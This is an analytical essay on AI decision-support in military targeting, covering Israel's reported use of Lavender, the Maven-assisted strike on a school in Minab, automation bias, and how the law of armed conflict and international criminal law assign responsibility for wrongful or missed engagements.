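Most of the claims about how officers used Lavender come from one investigation, Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), written for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. It relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence sources, who said that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war and that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

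Officers did not have to check thoroughly why Lavender had marked someone. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, one source said that staff normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. The Guardian published a similar account, but it is not independent confirmation because +972 had shared its material with the paper (Fortune, 2024) and the Guardian spoke to the same sources.

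If the description is right, the check would stop a strike on a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but it would not help an officer tell a male militant from his male neighbour. In signal detection terms, the officer's sensitivity (d′) among men would be zero, because the officer would approve every man the system marked, whether or not the system was right.

One officer spending twenty seconds on each of 37,000 people would need about 206 hours, or five weeks of work. At half an hour each, the review would take about nine years. No source says that officers reviewed the whole list this way. The time available for each name depends on how many names commanders want and how many staff they assign, and the reviewing officer does not control either number.

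According to Ynetnews, the sources said that an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and found them 90% accurate, after which the army approved the system's extensive use. The remaining 10% is presumably the share of *marked people* who were not militants. It can't be the share of *civilians* whom the system marked, because 10% of Gaza's roughly two million people would be about 200,000, far more than the 37,000 reportedly marked.

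On that reading, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrongly on the list. Nobody has published how many of these people the army attacked, so the figure is not a count of wrongful strikes. It also depends on how the unit established who was a militant, which the sources did not explain. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If the unit tested Lavender against similar data, its sample could have missed many errors.

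The 10% figure also excludes everyone else in the building. One source told the Guardian that they had authority to kill 15 to 20 civilians in an attack on a low-ranking man, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Suppose that 100 strikes each killed the marked man and two civilian relatives, and that ten of the marked men were civilians listed by mistake. The strikes would kill 210 civilians, 30 of them in the ten mistaken strikes. Removing those ten names from the list would prevent those 30 deaths but not the other 180.

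### The denial and a later account

The IDF rejects most of these claims. In a statement, it called the claim that these tools choose targets autonomously "completely false." It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and says that a person's inclusion can't be the sole basis for targeting him. Its rules also require a separate assessment for every strike.

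The statement mostly describes what the rules require, and the officers described what people did during a few weeks of war, so both could be partly true if staff ignored the rules. But they conflict on whether the army gave general permission to act on Lavender's output. The IDF gives no figures for how long its analysts spend on a suggestion or how many they reject, either of which would help settle the matter. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the IDF does not appear to deny using the technology to produce targets on a large scale.

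Kahn and colleagues offer a third version in a footnote to their West Point study. They think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. They cite a 2024 report by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin but don't explain what in it contradicts the 20-second claim, so the footnote gives a reason to doubt that claim but doesn't refute it.

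The two explanations may also be compatible. If commanders had decided that being on the list was enough, they were asking only for a brief check.

### When the rule accepts the error

Suppose a commander orders officers to approve every name on a list of 1,000, knowing that about 100 are wrong. The officers obey, and about 100 wrongful engagements follow. None of the officers has clearly made an error of commission in Skitka's sense, because the commander told them not to look for contradicting evidence.

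Suppose instead that the order requires the officers to confirm each name from a second source, and they skip this step because they trust the software. The same 100 people die, but this time the officers have made 100 errors of commission.

An inquiry that counts only operators' errors would find none in the first case and 100 in the second. Training officers to resist automation bias could help in the second case. In the first, it would change nothing unless they disobeyed, and only the commander could reduce the number of mistaken deaths by changing the rule. The commander chose to accept about 100 such deaths, though not which people would die. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes +972's claim that the IDF considered Lavender's 10% error rate tolerable. If that claim is correct, many of the wrongful strikes belong in the first case.

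Under a rule like this, a force that attacks only when it is at least 90% sure a person is a militant is treating a wrongful engagement as nine times as bad as a missed one, if harm to bystanders is left out. But Lavender's reported 90% was an average for the people it marked, so the least certain identifications must have been below 90%. If the force attacked people who were only 70% likely to be militants, it was treating a wrongful engagement as about 2.3 times as bad as a missed one in those strikes.

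### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

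On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, though other counts are higher. A preliminary American inquiry found the United States at fault, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer.

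The Pentagon has not published its full investigation of the strike on an Iranian school. In October, officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The fullest account so far is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. It relies on unnamed officials, who blamed an accumulation of smaller mistakes, including too much reliance on AI.

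The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* draws on the Bloomberg report to describe what happened next. The database still listed the site as a military facility, and intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target with high confidence in that label. US Central Command, which ran the attack, had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team looked at the site.

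EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day. Whoever approved the strike therefore made an error of commission, at least in the broad sense. Failing to pass on the 2019 note was an error of omission, but it is hard to blame the analyst, who had noticed the change and written it down.

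The "overreliance on AI" seems to have included an error of omission too. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, so they apparently took the absence of a warning to mean the record was sound. Palantir says that it is not responsible for identifying deficiencies in intelligence. If Maven had no such function at the time, it would have given no warning whether the record was right or wrong. Palantir has since added a tool that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, again relaying Bloomberg, the tool has already found some anomalies.

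Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) says CNN reported that commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence. If this is true, they ignored correct alerts, which is the opposite of trusting a machine too much. The evidence is weak because Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster relaying another outlet's report.

How much AI contributed to the error remains unknown. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and the later accounts don't necessarily contradict them. The wrong label was older than Maven's recommendation, and planners without AI would have started from the same database. But Maven reportedly cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, which may have removed a chance to catch the mistake. No public evidence shows whether a slower review would have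 caught it, or whether Claude had any part in ranking the school.

Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time. That figure doesn't help explain the mistake, which was in a record about the site and not in image recognition.

Talbert recommends that whoever authorises a strike first state in one sentence why the target qualifies. In this case, that person could have written "Revolutionary Guard facility" in good faith. Checking a second source, such as the 2019 note or the school's own website, would have been more useful.

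### More recommendations, more wrongful strikes

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, considers scale a more serious risk than automation bias, of which his own experiment found no evidence. He contrasts a human process that identifies 100 targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 in a day, or about 180 times as many over a year. He worries mainly that forces will carry out far more lawful strikes, because the law permits these attacks without requiring them, though the number of mistakes will also grow.

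In every row of the invented example below, 10% of recommendations are wrong and the staff have 100 working hours in total. The third column assumes that they stop 80% of the wrong recommendations however many there are. The last column assumes that they stop 80%, 50% and 10% as the time for each recommendation shrinks.

| Recommendations | Wrong ones | Wrongful strikes if checking stays equally good | Time for each | Wrongful strikes if checking gets worse |
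|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 60 minutes | 2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 6 minutes | 50 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 36 seconds | 900 |

In the third column, the error rate is constant, so wrongful and correct strikes both grow in proportion to the recommendations, and a force could argue that the balance between them is no worse than before. That argument doesn't hold for the last column, where 100 times as many recommendations produce 450 times as many wrongful strikes.

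The software's error rate may not stay constant either. An Israeli intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews said superiors were "always pressuring us" for more targets, and one way to find more is to accept weaker evidence. Suppose a list of 1,000 names is 5% wrong, and doubling it raises the overall rate to 10%. The number of wrong names rises from 50 to 200, so 15% of the added names are wrong, compared with 10% of the whole list.

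### What nobody has counted

The Minab school was one of more than 1,000 targets on the first day, so the known rate of wrongful strikes is just under 0.1%. The true rate may be higher. Investigators looked closely at Minab because many children died there, but a mistaken strike on an empty warehouse might never be investigated.

Neither country has published how many recommendations its staff rejected. Rejecting half could reflect strict checking or poor software, while rejecting almost none could reflect rubber-stamping or earlier screening by analysts who removed the bad suggestions. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to know which recommendations were right, and there is no public record of that for either war.

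Even less is known about missed targets. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a report of nearly 400 pages that the Army produced after an undetected Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March. The article does not mention AI playing any part. When targeting software leaves a launch site off a list, no such inquiry follows, because nobody knows the site is missing.

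Armed forces could estimate some of these numbers by sampling, as the Israeli unit reportedly did with Lavender. But checking the people Lavender had marked could not show how many militants it had missed.

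## Legal responsibility for attacking and for failing to stop an attack

The law of armed conflict forbids some attacks, but as Shereshevsky points out in his article on military AI, it does not oblige a force to attack every target it lawfully could. A wrongful attack can therefore violate the law, or even be a war crime, while overlooking a lawful target, such as an enemy launch site, usually breaks no law.

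Friendly fire is a wrongful engagement that these rules mostly do not cover. They protect civilians, civilian objects and people who are out of the fight, such as the wounded, but not a force from its own weapons. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, therefore asks whether the Patriot crew of March 2003 would have committed a war crime if it had hit a civilian aircraft instead of a British Tornado. The crew's belief that it was defending itself would not have exempted it from the rules in that case, because attacks include acts of defence.

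National military law punishes failures to act more readily than international law does. Under the American Uniform Code of Military Justice, a service member facing the enemy commits a crime by wilfully failing to do their utmost to destroy enemy forces that it is their duty to destroy, and the maximum penalty is death. A supervisor who doesn't notice a missile has not failed wilfully, but the code also punishes dereliction of duty, which includes neglect. Her own army may therefore hold her responsible for a missed engagement, but an international court hardly ever would. Protocol I requires each side to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from attack, but this is a much weaker requirement than a duty to intercept a particular missile.

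The United States and Israel, which operated most of the systems described so far, have not joined Protocol I or the International Criminal Court (ICC). They accept some of the same rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Britain and most other European states have joined both.

### When silence breaks the rules

Under Article 57 of Protocol I, those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. An attack must also be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, but the article does not specify who must do this. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that this duty falls only on those with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack.

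A supervisor in veto mode clearly has the authority to stop an attack, since that is her job. Whether she has the practical possibility of stopping it depends on the length of the countdown. If she has two minutes and a flight plan on the next screen, she can find out that the track is an airliner and stop the launch. Two seconds is too short for that, so she would not breach her duty by failing to intervene.

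The words "becomes apparent" are harder to interpret. A supervisor can't escape the duty to stop an attack by never looking at the screen, even though, read literally, nothing then becomes apparent to her. Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians, and a person whose only task is to watch an attack takes no care if she ignores it. But the article doesn't specify how much checking is enough. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones, so a supervisor who had time to open the flight plan and didn't has probably fallen short, while one whose screens all repeated the software's mistake probably has not.

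If the veto window is too short for anyone to use, the decision that matters is the earlier choice of how and where to set up the weapon. Planners must also take feasible precautions when they choose weapons and methods. For example, an officer who sets a battery beside a busy airline route to veto mode with a ten-second countdown could have chosen approval mode or put the battery elsewhere.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that AI lets forces plan and carry out attacks at a speed and scale that can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible. A force can reasonably argue that it did everything feasible at that speed when its ship is under missile attack, because the enemy sets the pace. The argument is much weaker when the force is attacking buildings on a list, because it could have attacked fewer of them each day.

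A breach of Article 57 is primarily a breach by the state. To convict the supervisor, a prosecutor has to prove that she committed a particular crime, which nearly always requires proving her state of mind.

### One strike in both modes

Coco works through a case that fits both control modes. An armed drone patrols an area, and its software classifies a vehicle as an enemy military one. In the first version, the drone requests permission to fire and the operator grants it. In the second, the drone begins the attack, and the operator could override it but doesn't. The vehicle turns out to be a civilian car. Suppose that in both versions the operator believed the software.

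The obvious charge at the ICC would be intentionally directing an attack against civilians. The prosecutor would have to show that the operator directed an attack, that its object was civilian, and that she intended civilians to be its object. The Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, requires both intent and knowledge unless a crime's definition provides otherwise. Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists, or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. In a 2009 decision, ICC judges interpreted this as requiring near certainty, so seeing a risk and accepting it is not enough.

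The operator who wrongly approved the strike appears to have directed an attack. But she thought the car was a military vehicle, and Coco concludes that such a mistake will probably rule out both knowledge and intent. In that case, the strike would not be a war crime under the Rome Statute.

The operator who failed to veto it made the same mistake, so she would escape conviction for the same reason. The prosecutor would also have to show that doing nothing can count as directing an attack. Coco assumes that supervising the weapon's choices is enough, which is disputable because the negotiators of the Rome Statute dropped a draft general rule on omissions and lawyers still disagree about how far the statute covers them.

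If the operator switched the drone on herself, the prosecutor could point to that act instead. But she could not have known then that the drone would target this car, and by the time she could have known, she was no longer doing anything. The prosecutor would have to argue that her failure to stop the attack was itself the criminal conduct, because she had a legal duty to stop it.

The control mode therefore makes little difference to an honest operator. It may matter a good deal if she was not honest:

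| What the operator believed | Wrong approval | Missing veto |
|---|---|---|
| She knew that the car was civilian | War crime | War crime, if silence can count as directing an attack |
| She thought that it might well be civilian | Probably no crime at the ICC, but possibly one where recklessness is enough | The same, if silence counts |
| She honestly believed the software | No war crime, but possibly a negligence offence under national law | The same |
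| She did not look | Possibly reckless, since she approved a strike without knowing what it would hit | Probably no war crime, but possibly neglect of duty |

Coco has little doubt that an operator who recognises the machine's error and deliberately lets the attack go ahead is legally responsible, since that conduct is intentional. Intent would be harder to prove in veto mode than when the operator must approve an attack, because there would be no record that she pressed a button while certain information was on her screen. An operator who wanted the civilians dead could claim that she had been watching another drone.

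Legal scholars have looked for ways to convict people who trust a machine too readily. Tim McFarland has proposed that the ICC treat "wilful blindness" as knowledge. This would cover someone who realises that a target is very probably civilian and avoids checking so that she can later deny knowing. No ICC judgment has adopted the idea, and Coco observes that even if the court did, the prosecutor might still be unable to prove intent. The proposal also wouldn't cover most people with automation bias, who skip the check because they expect it to confirm the machine's output.

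The ICC can also try people for launching an attack that they know will cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. A footnote to the court's definition of this crime requires the accused to have judged the harm excessive. If the vehicle really was military but the software overlooked a crowded bus beside it, an operator who relied on the software's estimate will usually not have made that judgment.

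### Honest mistakes and careless ones

A false belief about the facts is a defence at the ICC if it removes the required intent or knowledge. The belief must be honest but need not be reasonable, although judges may conclude that the accused never held a wildly unreasonable belief. An operator who attacks one civilian while believing that the machine has targeted another does not have this defence, because the operator still intended to attack a civilian.

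People with no right to take part in the fighting can't rely on this in the same way. In 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men of murder in their absence for their part in shooting down Flight MH17. The court thought they had probably meant to bring down a military aircraft. This did not excuse them, because they were not lawful combatants and so had no right to shoot down any aircraft.

Some courts have accepted a lower standard than the ICC's. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commentary on Protocol I interprets a "wilful" attack on civilians as including a reckless one, in which the attacker is not certain of the result but accepts that it may happen. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed this interpretation. Coco thinks this standard could cover an operator who foresaw that the machine might be wrong and had reason to be more careful, but would not cover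 one who had no reason to doubt the machine or whose bias kept her from noticing the risk.

An operator who suspects a mistake and approves the attack anyway may be reckless, while one who trusts the software completely is not. Oddly, stronger automation bias therefore gives operators more protection from liability.

Most operators probably fall between the two. The students in the 1999 flight simulator knew that their aid could fail, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. If knowing that a machine sometimes fails made every use of it reckless, nobody could lawfully use an imperfect weapon. But hardly any biased operator would be reckless if the law required a suspicion about the specific target. A court would have to settle on a standard in between, such as whether the operator saw and ignored a warning on the screen.

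Negligence does not require awareness of the risk. In English law, a person is negligent if she takes an unjustifiable risk and so falls below the standard of a reasonable person. The Model Penal Code, an influential American draft, requires a "gross deviation" from that standard. Under either test, automation bias could be the reason to convict an operator rather than acquit her.

The laboratory results make a gross deviation harder to prove. If about two-thirds of wrong instructions fool ordinary people, following one is hardly a gross deviation from ordinary behavior. A prosecutor could answer that a trained officer who controls a missile should do better than an undergraduate in an experiment. That is fair if the military trained the officer to spot the system's mistakes, but the Patriot crew in Kuwait had learned mainly to react quickly and trust the system.

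Coco suggests that lawmakers consider new offences based on negligence, or even on strict liability, which requires no guilty state of mind. These offences would carry lower sentences than intentional crimes, and the hope is that they would make operators take more care. Jens David Ohlin has proposed an offence of recklessly committing an international crime. There is little evidence that the threat of punishment would make operators more careful. Coco concedes that researchers disagree about whether accountability reduces automation bias, and in the experiment with professional pilots, making them accountable had no significant effect.

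Fear of prosecution could also lead supervisors to reject good recommendations. Coco recognises that training people to distrust machines carries this risk, and the threat of prison presumably carries at least as much.

Coco also suggests requiring operators to explain in full why they validated a target or did not veto it. This suits an officer reviewing a list of buildings. In veto mode, however, a supervisor who had to write a reason for every attack she allowed would need more time than most countdowns provide. If the weapon waited for her explanation, it would in effect be in approval mode.

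### What commanders can answer for

Command responsibility is the clearest case in which international criminal law punishes inaction. Article 87 of Protocol I requires states to make commanders prevent breaches by their subordinates and ensure that those subordinates know their obligations. Under Article 86, superiors share responsibility for a breach if they knew it was coming, or had information from which they should have concluded that it was, and did not take all feasible measures to stop it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute goes further for military commanders, allowing conviction if they *should have known* that their forces were committing crimes and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures.

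That is a much lower standard than the one for the operator, and it seems well suited to a commander who puts exhausted, badly trained people in charge of a weapon. But the commander is responsible only for crimes that subordinates commit, and an operator who makes an honest mistake has not committed one. For this reason, Coco doubts that this route would work, though he considers it more promising than the alternatives. On the orthodox view, the weapon does not count as a subordinate either. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias have argued that a forbidden act should be enough, even if no morally responsible being committed it, but no court has accepted this.

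It may be easier to hold a commander responsible for their own orders. An officer who approves one name from a list that is 10% wrong can honestly believe that the man is probably a militant, but the commander who orders 1,000 strikes from that list knows that about 100 will hit people who are not militants. That looks very much like awareness that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events, which is the ICC's strict standard.

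This argument is too broad. Under it, almost anyone who commanded a large campaign would be guilty, because even if the list were 99% accurate, the chance that all 1,000 names were right would be only about one in 23,000. Some lawyers also hold that an attacker must aim to harm civilians to be guilty. A court that wanted to use the argument would need a further test, presumably whether the commander could feasibly have removed more of the wrong names. A commander who refused to allow a second check would then be in a worse position than one who ordered every available check and still made mistakes.

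### States, manufacturers and military discipline

A state can be held responsible for a wrongful attack even when it is difficult to convict individuals. Under Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and in general international law an omission can breach a duty just as an act can. A state therefore can't escape responsibility by switching its batteries to veto mode, even if staying silent differs morally from pressing a button. A claimant also doesn't usually have to prove that any particular person had a guilty mind.

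The claimant still has to prove a breach, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target counts as a breach. Governments often settle without resolving the question. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability.

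Victims are less likely to succeed in claims against the companies that build the weapons. Families of the airliner's passengers also sued contractors that had worked on the Aegis system, and an American appeals court rejected the claim in 1992 because the deaths arose from combat. A designer could be guilty of a war crime for deliberately programming a weapon to attack civilians, but almost certainly not for building a confusing display like the Vincennes's.

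Military discipline can reach an honest operator more easily than any of these. A charge of dereliction requires proof that she had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it. The charge can cover both approving a strike without checking it and failing to watch a countdown, whether the result was a wrongful engagement or a missed one. Forces can also use milder measures, such as the reprimand an Army board recommended for the Patriot director who did not abort the missile. The weakness of military discipline is that the force judges its own people, and it may prefer blaming a junior operator to examining the settings and training its senior officers chose.

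### What the current rules require

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). One of its stated purposes is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which its glossary defines as the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. This definition does not cover missed engagements. It also fits a weapon that goes astray better than a supervisor who approves the wrong target, because in one sense the supervisor did intend to hit that target.

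American policy requires the design of a weapon to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it is enough for a human to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously, so a person does not have to approve each shot. The Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. Approval mode, veto mode and a weapon without any live supervisor can therefore all comply.

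The directive favours caution in one respect. If a weapon can't complete an engagement as the commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The default is then not to fire, which is meant to prevent wrongful engagements even if others are missed.

The directive is more permissive for certain defensive weapons. New autonomous weapons normally need a special review by senior officials, but supervised ones that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they target objects rather than people. A missed engagement is likely to do the most harm in these cases. The directive therefore weighs the two outcomes differently depending on the situation, much as the threshold formula does, although it gives no ratio for comparing their harms.

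This version may not last. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a published replacement, so the 2023 text still seems to be current in December. Congress may add its own requirements. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate draft on autonomous weapons and a less detailed House version that also instructs the Pentagon to update the directive. Neither is certain to become law.

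The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not legally binding. It calls for training against automation bias and for safeguards that let forces detect unintended behaviour and disengage or deactivate a system. These safeguards help only if someone uses them in time, so they are most relevant to omissions in veto mode.

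A United Nations group of governmental experts has spent years drafting a text on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Drafts from 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which does not specify whether a supervisor must approve each attack or only be able to stop it. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

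Their review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed formal negotiations on binding rules, and that around 100 supported such rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the states instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. As of December 2026, the UN text remains a draft with no legal force.

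The ICRC said it regretted the outcome. It wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. Its proposal, like the American directive, aims to prevent attacks that should not happen. Both leave missed engagements to the armed forces, which already have good reason to worry about them.

The directive, the declaration and the 2025 drafts of the UN text do not distinguish a supervisor's errors of commission from errors of omission. Neither they nor Protocol I set a tolerated rate for wrongful or missed engagements. Protocol I requires forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but gives no probability at which doubt begins. Governments have an understandable reason to avoid a number, since a permitted rate of wrongful attacks would look like permission to kill a certain share of civilians by mistake.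 Commanders can still choose a rate themselves, as the Israeli army reportedly did when it accepted that 10% of Lavender's names were wrong.
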